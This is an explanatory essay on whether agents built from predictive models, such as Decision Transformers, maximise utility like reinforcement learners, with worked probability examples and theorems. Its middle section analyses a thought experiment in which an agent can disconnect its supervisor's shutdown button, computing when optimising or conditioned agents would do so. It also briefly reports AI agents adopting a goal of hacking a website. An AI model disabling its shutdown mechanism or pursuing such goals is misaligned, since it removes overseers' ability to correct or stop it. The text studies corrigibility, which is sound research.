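# Do agents built from predictive models maximise utility? Imitation-based agents compared with reinforcement learning

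## Two ways to obtain an agent, and what maximising utility means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and produces an action, which changes the environment. Engineers have two broad ways of making one. In reinforcement learning, they define a numerical reward and adjust the system so that its actions produce more of it. The other way starts with a predictive model, which has learned from recorded data to predict what comes next, including the actions of whoever appears in the recordings. A program that carries out the predicted actions turns the model into an imitation-based agent.

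Theorists often describe a capable agent as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. Reinforcement learning is designed to produce such agents. It is less clear whether imitation-based agents also maximise expected utility. The question matters most when the highest-scoring behaviour is unwelcome, for instance when an agent could raise its score by disconnecting its own shutdown button. It is hard to answer partly because "maximises utility" can mean several things.

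### A game of three cards

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a game small enough to solve by hand. A player lays down three cards one at a time, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds score 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart scores 1 with probability one half, and every other sequence scores 0.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, which here means the chance of playing a diamond after each possible sequence of earlier cards. The reward is the number the agent receives from the environment at each step, and the return is the total reward over one run. In this game the only reward comes after the last card. Because both the policy and the reward involve chance, one compares policies by expected return, the average over many runs. A player who flips a fair coin for every card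 wins with three diamonds in one-eighth of games and wins after opening with a heart in another quarter, for an expected return of 0.375. Always opening with a heart gives 0.5, and always playing diamonds gives 1. Always playing diamonds is an optimal policy, meaning that no policy has a higher expected return.

One family of reinforcement learning methods finds such a policy by estimating action values. An action's value is the expected return after taking it, assuming the best play from then on. The estimates spread backwards from the end of the game. After two diamonds, a third is worth 1 and a heart is worth 0. A second diamond is therefore worth 1, because the best play is to follow it with a third. By the same reasoning, an opening diamond is worth 1, while an opening heart is worth 0.5. Textbooks call this backward step a Bellman backup. Once trained, the agent takes the action with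 the highest value.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, shifting its probabilities toward actions that preceded high returns over many games. If the learner starts by choosing cards with coin flips, it would at first shift toward opening with a heart, because its own later cards usually spoil a run of diamonds. As its later play improves, opening with a diamond begins to yield higher returns, and the learner shifts toward that instead. Its current play therefore affects what it learns next, which is not true of an agent that only predicts recorded players.

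### From predicting actions to taking them

The simplest imitation-based agent copies recorded behaviour. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves. Playing its predicted moves on a real board turns the predictor into a chess-playing agent, though nobody rewarded it for winning. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the recordings. A perfect copy has the same expected return as the behaviour policy, mistakes included. For example, a perfect copy trained on coin-flipping card players has an expected return of 0.375.

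Recordings usually also show how each run ended, so engineers can condition on the outcome. Success conditioning means acting as the behaviour policy did in the runs that succeeded. Douglas and colleagues calculate that only a third of the coin-flippers' winning games opened with a diamond, so the conditioned agent opens with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, it always completes the set, since no other continuation ever won. Its expected return is two thirds, which is far better than that of the players it learned from but well short of optimal. More recordings of the same players would not help, because the model's predictions about them are already exact.

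Return conditioning uses a number instead of plain success. The standard example is the model in *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which is built on the same kind of neural network as GPT language models. Each recorded run is rewritten as a sequence with three items per time step: the return-to-go (the sum of rewards from that moment to the end of the run), the state, and the action. The network receives the last few steps of this sequence and is trained by ordinary prediction to output the next action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the training involves no value function, policy gradient or critic (a separate component that scores actions).

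In the recordings, the return-to-go is known because the run is over. At test time the future rewards are unknown, so the operator supplies a target instead. The network outputs an action, the environment returns a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target. This repeats until the run ends.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shortest-path problem on a fixed graph, where each step before reaching the goal node brings a reward of −1. An agent three steps from the goal starts with a target return of −3, which becomes −2 after one step. Their training data consisted entirely of random walks, yet the model produced optimal paths when they conditioned it on the highest returns. Some of the random walks had followed good routes by chance, and conditioning picked these out. The test case favours the method, though, because finding a short path on a fixed graph involves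 no luck in the environment, unlike drawing a winning heart in the card game, which depends entirely on luck.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Prompting it is much like giving a Decision Transformer a target return, since both narrow down which recorded behaviour the model continues. Today's assistants are trained further, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a model of the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but this later training typically makes it so. Because assistants usually combine both kinds of training, a result about pure predictors does not automatically apply to them.

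### What "maximises utility" can mean

Saying that an agent maximises utility may mean that its policy is optimal for a stated reward. This reading is the easiest to check. The success-conditioned agent in the card game fails it, because it achieves two thirds when 1 is possible. The standard is harsh, since an agent can fall short through lack of skill alone. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by comparing a model's performance on a task with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score as fully goal-directed if it does its best with the measurements it has.

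In a looser sense, an agent maximises utility if its behaviour fits some utility function, regardless of the reward its makers intended. People already talk about deployed systems this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes hundreds of AI agents that in July 2026 adopted the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, which came from another AI agent, not a human. According to the same paper, mathematicians have yet to define "goal" in a precise, measurable way.

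Or the speaker may mean that the system represents possible outcomes and searches for actions that lead to the preferred ones. A system can be optimal without searching, and vice versa. A lookup table with "diamond" in every row plays the card game optimally without any search, while a chess program that searches every line two moves deep will still lose to a strong player.

Without some restriction on the utility function, the claim about fit is empty, because every policy maximises some utility function. For any deterministic policy, we can define a utility over whole histories (the full record of observations and actions) that assigns 1 to each action the policy would take at that point and 0 to any other, so the policy gets the maximum at every step. For example, a card player who always lays heart, diamond, heart maximises a utility function that rewards laying heart, diamond, heart.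 If the policy randomises, a constant utility function works, because every action is then equally good.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces the constant case to a classical result in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. The result is that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. The paper adds that one can describe a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

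The dispute arose from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent behaves as though it maximised the expectation of some utility function. Agents that violate the conditions can lose money. For example, an agent that will pay a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to swap C for A ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* sets out Rohin Shah's reply to the inference that any sufficiently capable system must therefore pursue goals. Shah argues that every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

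AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates Shah's point using the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The post accepts his logic but argues that it misses a connection between consistency and goals, because pressure toward consistency is also pressure toward goals.

We can accept both points. An agent that goes round the circle loses if its utility depends on what it ends up holding, but succeeds if its utility counts the swaps themselves. So the pressure toward goals exists only once something else, such as the way people train and select systems, has made outcomes matter.

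Theorists therefore restrict the candidates. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines utility over final outcomes and excludes the uniform function, because a system indifferent between all outcomes has in effect no final goals. Abel and colleagues list other restrictions, including a preference for simple reward functions and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, by which we attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us understand it. They conclude that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary". That seems too strong. The investigator has to choose a restriction, but under that restriction a system can turn out not to have a goal, so the claim that it has one is not empty.

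Any such restriction is hard to apply to predictors. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* accepts that a peculiar utility function can describe a GPT-like model before fine-tuning, but considers the description misleading. Training grades each prediction immediately, which gives the model no incentive to take intermediate steps, or actions that are useful only for a later payoff. In a game of thousands of moves, almost everything a reinforcement learner does is an intermediate step.

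However, the two methods differ by degree, in how much freedom the training signal leaves between an action and its grade. In the discussion under *Implied utilities of simulators are broad dense and shallow*, the author points out that designers often give a reinforcement learner extra rewards along the way, and could keep adding them until the reward covers every output. At that limit, reinforcement learning reproduces imitation.

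### Measuring fit: maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's test. A policy is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions better than chance by assuming that it optimises that function.

The hypothesis needs to cover incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. So for every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, which adds no assumptions beyond the level of success. (Entropy is the measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$ these policies have a simple form,

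$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right),$$

where $\beta$ stands for the agent's degree of competence. At $\beta = 0$ choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action takes all the probability. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the predictive gain of the best-fitting member of this family over a uniform guess among the $n$ available actions:

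$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

With several decisions in a row, one adds up the gains.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to $\beta = \log 2$, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A uniform guess averages −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always heads for the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, and one that moves at random has 0.

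Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. An agent that cannot affect the utility scores 0. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from random. When the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest one across a class of candidate functions.

MacDermott and colleagues showed in a small grid world that MEG and optimality are different quantities. The agent had to reach a corner of the grid without falling off a cliff. When they mixed random moves into an optimal policy, MEG dropped toward zero, as expected. But MEG for the true reward also dropped when they enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four, even though each policy they tested there was optimal for its own reward. More policies do well when the goal region is larger, so doing well is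 weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal.

The measure avoids the triviality objection by leaving the agent's own actions out of the utility function. The mouse's utility depends on whether it gets the cheese, and no choice of numbers for "cheese" and "no cheese" can make a random mouse look purposeful. If the utility function included actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. The investigator has to name something beyond the text that the model might be steering, and a low score may only mean that they named the wrong thing.

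Computing MEG also requires running various policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. Two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if one early move sends them to different parts of the environment. More generally, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

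The measure depends only on what an agent does, so it doesn't show how an imitation-based agent chooses its actions. If we train a predictive model on the 80% mouse until its predictions are exact, then let it act in the same corridor, it also scores 0.19, whether it contains a search for cheese or a two-line table of habits.

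## A thought experiment: the game with a shutdown button

In the card game, success conditioning falls short of the optimal policy, and nobody benefits from the shortfall. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a game in which a similar shortfall is desirable. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it or switch it off.

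Player 1 is playing an Atari video game for a high score. Player 2 is a supervisor with a shutdown button that stops Player 1 from acting and drops its reward to 0. Player 2 has a 1% chance of pressing the button in any given game. Player 1 can disconnect the button on any turn without giving up its normal move. The optimal policy is to disconnect the button as soon as possible, and Raymond D expects ordinary reinforcement learning to find that policy.

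In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that this is difficult, because agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so sets back their other goals. Raymond D claims that a Decision Transformer could play the Atari game well and still leave the button alone.

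### One round in numbers

The post's only figure is the 1%, but a few assumed figures make the claim easy to check. Suppose that Player 1 decides once, at the start, whether to disconnect the button, that 0.1% of recorded players disconnected it, and that an uninterrupted game succeeds half the time, where success means reaching some chosen score.

In a million recorded games, 1,000 players disconnected the button, and 500 of them succeeded. The other 999,000 left it connected. Player 2 shut down 9,990 of their games, and half of the remaining 989,010 players (494,505) succeeded. Of the 495,005 successful players, 500 (0.1010%) had disconnected the button.

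A plain copy of the recorded players disconnects the button in 0.1000% of games. An agent that conditions on success does so in 0.1010%, and the optimal policy does so every time. The conditioned agent still succeeds almost as often as the optimal policy, in about 49.5% of games compared with 50%.

Douglas and colleagues write success conditioning as $p_\pi(a \mid s, R=1)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ among the successful runs of the behaviour policy $\pi$. In most successful runs of the shutdown game, the agent never touched the button and was lucky that Player 2 didn't press it. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba attribute the failures of Decision Transformers in random environments to this kind of luck.

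Conditioning can still improve the rest of the agent's play, because recorded players vary a lot in their ordinary moves and those moves strongly affect the score. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* supports this claim. It reports that a single model trained on recordings of 41 Atari games scored notably higher than the play in its training data, which was already at about human level.

### When the agent does disconnect

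Bayes' rule gives the general pattern. Write $D$ for disconnecting the button, $C$ for leaving it connected, $q$ for the chance of a shutdown and $u$ for the chance that an uninterrupted game succeeds. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{success})}{P(C \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(D)}{P(C)} \times \frac{u}{(1-q)\,u} = \frac{P(D)}{P(C)} \times \frac{1}{1-q}.$$

Conditioning on success multiplies the odds of disconnecting by $1/(1-q)$. The chance $u$ cancels, so the difficulty of the Atari game doesn't matter. With $q$ at 1%, the multiplier is 1.0101, which raises the probability of disconnecting from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1.01 in 1,000. A maximiser disconnects whenever doing so raises its chance of success, however slightly, and however rarely the players did it.

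Raymond D warns that the example is likely to fail if Player 2 needs two successive actions to shut the game down, and the reason follows from the formula. Suppose Player 2 must lift a cover before pressing the button, and Player 1 can see the cover. While the cover is down, $q$ is small and the agent almost never disconnects the button. Once the cover is up, $q$ is the chance that a press will follow, which may be close to 1. If a press followed in 99.9% of the recorded games that got this far, the multiplier is 1,000. Even if only 0.1% of recorded players disconnected the button at that point, the conditioned agent does so about half the time, because nearly everyone who left it connected lost.

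In the table, the recorded rate of disconnection stays at 0.1% while the chance of a shutdown varies. The optimal policy succeeds in 50% of games in every row.

| Chance of shutdown | Odds multiplied by | Conditioned agent disconnects | Conditioned agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.10% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.20% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.99% | 5.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50.0% | 25.0% |

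So the agent performs well with the button connected only when shutdowns are rare. At a 90% chance of shutdown, disconnecting the button would raise its chance of success from 5% to 50%, yet it does so in only 1% of games and usually loses. When a shutdown is nearly certain, it recovers some of its performance by disconnecting the button. This is awkward for a supervisor, who most needs the button to work after deciding to use it.

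### Objections from the comments

One commenter on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* suggested a game in which Player 2 might press the button on any turn and the operator asks for a score far higher than any in the recordings. The commenter argued that a model that generalises well should work out that such a score requires disconnecting the button. If the chance of a press is 1% per turn, about one game in a thousand lasts 690 turns with the button connected. Asking for a score that takes that long to reach has the same effect as lifting the cover. By the formula, the agent then disconnects the button at the start about half the time.

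Raymond D replied that the model learns which action to expect from agents that win, not which action leads to winning. He imagined a training set in which 99% of players begin by slapping a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. If half of the survivors win, as do half of the players who never slapped it, then about 99% of winners slapped the button, and the agent will slap it too. The example supports his point about the mechanism, but it also makes "corrigible" seem too generous a word for this agent. It leaves the shutdown button connected and takes a pointless risk with the other one for the same reason, which is that most recorded players did so and rarely lost because of it.

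The commenter answered that if a score is very unlikely with the button connected, then disconnecting it will be fairly common among players who reach that score, even if it is rare overall. This is correct and consistent with Raymond D's reply, because in his example the two actions lead to success almost equally often, whereas in the commenter's example leaving the button connected almost never does.

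They disagree about what a network will do when the operator requests a score that no recorded player reached. With no such players to count, the answer depends on how the network extrapolates. Raymond D wrote that he was "pretty confused" about this and considered it at least partly an empirical question. The commenter thought it mattered for safety because people will ask for unprecedented results, some of which may be hard to achieve without resisting control.

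Raymond D also acknowledged that a small chance of disconnecting on every turn adds up. If the rate were 0.1% per turn, a game of 1,000 turns would include a disconnection about 63% of the time, though the recorded players would then have disconnected about as often. He proposed lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours the most likely actions when it samples. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which would reduce the chance of disconnecting in one round from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

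He expected this to do little harm to the agent's play elsewhere, but that depends on the game. In the card game, halving the temperature lowers the chance of opening with a diamond from a third to a fifth, and the expected return drops from about 0.67 to 0.6. Lowering the temperature can also make the agent more likely to disconnect the button. This happens when the chance of a shutdown is high enough that disconnecting is already the more likely action.

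Another commenter asked where the recordings come from. If a reinforcement learner produced them, the optimisation is already in the data. If they come from random play, the commenter expected the agent to still be quite random after one round of conditioning, but to learn to disconnect after many rounds of retraining on its own games.

### Asking the same model a different question

A model trained on complete runs can predict rewards as well as actions. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* proposes having the model predict the total future reward after each possible action, then taking the action with the highest prediction. In the shutdown game, the model predicts success with probability 0.5 after disconnecting and 0.495 otherwise, so an agent that chooses this way disconnects every time.

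The training data and the model are the same as before. Only the program that turns predictions into actions has changed. Predictions of what a successful player would do depend on how often players took each action, whereas a program that compares how well each action turns out is unaffected by that frequency and will choose an action for an advantage of half a percentage point. The post presents the Decision Transformer's method as a shortcut that gives up some performance. In the shutdown game, the lost performance is what the agent would gain by disconnecting the button.

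However, the second method needs accurate predictions about actions that few players took. A million recorded games include only 1,000 disconnections, and the success rate in a sample of that size typically differs from the true rate by about 1.6 percentage points. The true advantage of disconnecting is only 0.5 points. A model that estimated the two rates by counting would therefore rank the actions wrongly more than a third of the time, and the agent would then leave the button connected. Counting would need about 40 million games for the advantage to exceed two standard errors. A model that had learned what the button does could need far fewer.

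A reply to the post describes a version of this problem that is harder to correct. An agent must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and its model wrongly predicts that taking the ten will yield nothing. The agent takes the five, so it never sees evidence against the prediction. The standard remedy is to have the agent try each action occasionally while the model is being trained. In the shutdown game, the few players who disconnected the button provide that variety.

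An agent that takes the action with the best predicted result may not play optimally over several moves, even if its predictions are exact. In the card game, a model of coin-flipping players predicts a return of 0.25 after an opening diamond and 0.5 after an opening heart. The agent therefore always opens with a heart and averages 0.5, less than the two thirds it would get with success conditioning. The predictions are correct for players who flip coins for their remaining cards, but this agent would have followed a diamond with two more diamonds. This problem does not arise in the shutdown game because the agent makes only one decision about the button there.

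### How unlike a utility maximiser?

Raymond D concludes that predictive model agents are "fundamentally unlike utility maximisers". This is true of agents that condition on success, but not of every agent built from a predictive model, since the same model produces a maximiser of the one-round game when the program compares predicted results. He also makes a more modest claim, which follows from the arithmetic, that the process that teaches predictive model agents to score well need not teach them to resist shutdown.

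We can test the stronger claim by reversing the goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players that make identical moves, one by searching ahead and the other by reading from a giant lookup table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the player that searches still plays optimally, while the one that uses the table plays terribly. In the shutdown game, an agent that maximises success always disconnects the button, and if it switches to minimising success, it never does. When the operator conditions the imitation-based agent on failure instead of success, its rate of disconnecting falls only from 0.1010% to 0.0990%, so its choice hardly depends on the goal.

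*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sets out the same predictive test for goals that MacDermott and colleagues use. An observer who applies this test by assuming that the agent wants a high score might predict its joystick moves well and still be wrong about the button in 999 games out of 1,000. So an agent can look like a maximiser in normal play and not act like one at the decision that matters most to the supervisor. Raymond D compares the effect to a quantiliser, an agent that samples from the best fraction of a base distribution of actions instead of taking the best one.

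The thought experiment is a counterexample to the claim that every agent capable of scoring well will also disconnect its shutdown button. It does not show how often real agents resemble the one in the game, because the game's convenient features are assumptions. For example, Raymond D accepts in the comments that he assumes players in the training data who disconnect the button are no better or worse at the game than the rest.

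The argument also assumes a well-calibrated predictor. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* presents predictors as a possible path to corrigibility, but it uses the word only for models that in effect perform a Bayesian update on their inputs. This excludes models that fine-tuning has made less well calibrated, whether by reinforcement learning or another method.

The result depends most on whom the model learned to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) assumes that purely predictive models will never do anything as drastic as turning the world into a supercomputer to improve their predictions, unless they are predicting an agent that would. The same exception applies to disconnecting the button. If a reinforcement learner had produced the recordings and disconnected the button in 99% of them, the conditioned agent would do so in 99.01% of games.

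## Proofs that conditioning on a high return differs from maximising expected return

In the card game, success conditioning achieves only two thirds of the optimal return, no matter how many recordings the model learns from. Since 2022, theorists have worked out how generally this shortfall occurs when an operator asks for a specific return rather than just success, and have found conditions under which it disappears.

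### The policy that perfect conditioning yields

A Decision Transformer learns to predict a recorded player's next action from the situation and the return that the player went on to collect. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what it learns in the ideal case, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to match every frequency in the data. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(g \mid s, a)$ for the chance that a recorded player who does so collects a return of $g$ from then on. By Bayes' rule, an agent conditioned on $g$ follows the policy

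$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s) \, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so the agent's preferences depend only on how often players took an action and how often that action led to $g$. In the card game, where an opening heart led to a win twice as often as an opening diamond, the formula gives the diamond a probability of one third, as before.

A maximiser would average over all the returns that an action might bring, whereas the formula uses the chance of one particular return.

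### When conditioning is optimal

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a conditioned agent comes close to the return it is asked for under three conditions. The return has to occur in the data, with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded runs from every starting situation reaching it. The environment has to be nearly deterministic, so that each action has one expected result (a reward and a next situation) and produces anything else with probability at most $\epsilon$. And the operator has to update the target consistently, subtracting each reward as it arrives, as the program around a Decision Transformer does. If a run has $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, then

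$$g - J(\pi_g) \le \epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2,$$

where $J(\pi_g)$ is the agent's expected return. If the target varies with the starting situation, $g$ is its average.

In the simplest case, $\epsilon$ is zero and the environment is deterministic. The starting situation can still be random, but the same actions from the same start always earn the same return. An agent that chooses each action as the players with return $g$ did will reproduce those players' sequences of actions over a whole run, so it earns $g$ every time. If $g$ is the highest return possible from that start, the agent is optimal.

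Once the environment has some randomness, a few of the runs that reached $g$ got there by luck, and they make up a larger share when the target is rarely reached. Suppose one run in 10,000 gets lucky. If a tenth of all runs reach the target, lucky runs make up only a thousandth of the runs the agent imitates. If one run in 5,000 reaches it, they could make up half. The bound can therefore quickly become useless as $\alpha$ falls. In a ten-step game with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, it allows a shortfall of 0.12 when $\alpha = 0.1$, but more than 10, the maximum possible score, when $\alpha = 0.001$.

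To get an optimal agent, the operator must also know which return to condition on. Dynamic programming methods, which are built on the Bellman backup, require neither this knowledge nor a nearly deterministic environment.

### Luck that no target removes

An agent can perform badly if it is given the wrong target return. Suppose one action always returns 0.99, while another returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and recorded players chose them equally often. If the operator asks for a return of 1, the agent always takes the gamble, because only the gamble ever returned 1, and it averages 0.01. If the operator asks for 0.99 instead, the agent always takes the first action and gets 0.99.

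Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no target return makes the agent always choose the better action. With their $\epsilon$ set to 0.01, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.01. Otherwise, both return 0. The recorded players took the good action only 1% of the time. In 10,000 runs, they take the good action 100 times and get a return of 1 in 99 of those runs. They take the bad action in the other 9,900 runs and also get a return of 1 in 99 of them. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.99.

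The agent's regret, the gap between its expected return and the optimal one, is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \epsilon$. The only other return in the data is 0, and an agent conditioned on 0 has even larger regret, because it almost always takes the bad action and averages about 0.01. The result is consistent with the theorem. A return of 1 occurs in 1.98% of the runs, so the bound allows a shortfall of 0.525 from the target, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. The same arithmetic applies in the shutdown game when a press is 99.9% certain: conditioning makes a rare action with a large advantage only as likely as a common one that seldom works.

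The worst possible outcome in these examples is 0, but Paster and colleagues describe a gambling game in which conditioning leads to an average loss. A player can choose a safe action that always pays 1 or one of two gambles that lose money on average. In the recorded games, players chose each of the three options a third of the time. The first gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so it must lose an average of 6 the other half of the time. The second never pays exactly 1. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses the safe action two thirds of the time and the first gamble one third of the time, for an average return of about −0.17.

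Suppose the operator asks for a return of 1. Of 600 recorded players, 200 took the safe action and earned 1. Another 200 took the gamble that can pay 1, and half of them won. A third of the 300 players who earned 1 had therefore gambled, so the agent gambles a third of the time, for an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17.$$

The agent could have earned 1 every time, which is what the operator asked for. The size of the losses doesn't affect its choice, because the model imitates only the players who ended with 1, and none of them lost. If each loss were 600 instead of 6, the agent would gamble just as often and average about −99.

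### Goals that an agent can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if an agent conditioned on it reaches it every time. They prove that a goal has this property if and only if, after any sequence of events and actions, what happens next has the same probabilities among the recorded runs that reached the goal as among all runs. A return of 1 in the gambling game fails this test because the gamble wins half the time overall but every time in the runs that earned 1.

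The proof is short. If the probabilities match, an agent that copies the successful players' choices generates the same runs as they did, all of which reached the goal. Conversely, if the agent never misses the goal, there are no failed runs to discard, so selecting the successful runs leaves the probabilities unchanged. In an earlier draft, the condition only required the probabilities to match given the latest situation and action. After other researchers found a counterexample, Paster and colleagues changed the condition to cover the whole history of the run, which the agent must also remember.

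In the shutdown game, winning is not consistently achievable. When the button stays connected, Player 2 presses it in 1% of games, but in none of the games that Player 1 wins. Leaving the button connected is consistently achievable, because it depends only on Player 1's own moves.

### Deterministic games that need too much data

When chance plays no part, conditioning on the best possible return works in principle, but it can take an enormous number of recordings to find a run that achieved it. In a game that Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct, the player first chooses between two paths. On the better path, the right action gives a reward of 1 at each step, but the recorded players take it only a tenth of the time. On the worse path, the right action gives a reward of 0.5, and they take it half the time. A wrong action on either path ends the rewards.

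Earning a return of $k$ on the better path takes $k$ right actions in a row, which has probability $0.1^k$. On the worse path it takes $2k$ right actions, which has the higher probability $0.25^k$. At a return of 5, the second probability is about 98 times the first. Raising the target therefore makes the agent more likely to choose the worse path, until the target exceeds $H/2$, the highest return possible on that path. The agent prefers the better path and plays it well only when the target is above $H/2$, but at most one recorded run in $10^{H/2}$ reaches such a return, or one in ten billion for a game of 20 steps.

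Dynamic programming only needs data in which each action has been tried in each situation. A few dozen runs would usually include the right action on the better path, which is enough to calculate that repeating it keeps yielding reward.

Even when the target occurs in the data, a given prediction error can lose more return if the target is rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure the network's prediction error by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Their bound on the lost return is proportional to the square root of that error and to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the smallest chance of the target in any situation. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs, so halving it takes 16 times as many runs. The corresponding bound for a practical dynamic programming algorithm shrinks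 even more slowly, with the fifth root.

### Combining parts of different runs

Dynamic programming can join the good parts of several mediocre runs into a run that nobody recorded. Researchers call this stitching. Return conditioning cannot do this in general, because the model learns from the total return of each run.

We can picture Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example as a small building. Half of the recorded players who start in room A go to a hall, where they all turn the wrong way, and the other half leave by another exit, so none of them earns anything. Players who start in room B go to the hall, turn the right way and earn 1. An agent that starts in room A could also earn 1 by going to the hall and turning the right way. The recordings contain both halves of this route, but no recorded player follows all of it.

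No player who started in room A earned 1, so asking for 1 there selects no runs. If the operator asks for 0, the agent goes to the hall half the time and, still conditioned on 0, turns the wrong way. If the operator broke the consistency rule and raised the target to 1 in the hall, the agent would succeed half the time. This may still fail with a Decision Transformer, because it conditions on the whole run so far and no player who came from room A ever turned the right way.

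By contrast, dynamic programming assigns the hall a value of 1 because of the runs from room B. Going from room A to the hall is therefore also worth 1, however badly the players from room A did once they got there.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove that this problem affects any algorithm that learns only from triples of situation, remaining return and action. They construct two deterministic environments that have different rewards but produce identical triples. The algorithm therefore produces the same agent for both, and in at least one of them the agent falls short of the optimum by at least one half, even though the data include every action in every situation.

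Another theorem by Zhou and colleagues applies to Decision Transformers with any amount of memory. The recordings contain two runs with the same low return but different first actions. They assume that a transformer asked for a higher return will mix the actions it has seen, so it sometimes starts with the wrong one.

Dynamic programming is only guaranteed to work if the network can represent the result of every backup, a requirement called Bellman completeness. Zhou and colleagues describe a series of environments in which a value network must grow in proportion to the number of situations to meet this requirement, while a return-conditioned network of fixed size can represent the optimal policy in each. Conditioning can therefore be the better method when the recordings include an expert's runs.

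The more recent *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) also suggests that larger networks can learn to stitch. It finds that temporal-difference learning, which performs Bellman backups on sampled experience, has an advantage when a task requires exact stitching but performs worse as tasks become more complex. The experiments covered only sparse rewards and a small set of methods. The results are compatible with the theorems, which rely on specially constructed cases and, for transformers, on an assumption about how the network extrapolates.

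### Does the agent maximise a different utility?

An agent that does not maximise expected return may not maximise its chance of reaching the requested return either. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* for agents conditioned on any outcome, such as arriving at a certain place. They also prove that the conditioned agent does at least as well at achieving the outcome as the behaviour policy it learned from.

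In the gambling game, the safe action always returns 1, so an agent that maximised its chance of a return of 1 would never gamble. But the conditioned agent gambles in a third of its games and loses half of those, so it gets a return of 1 in only five games out of six.

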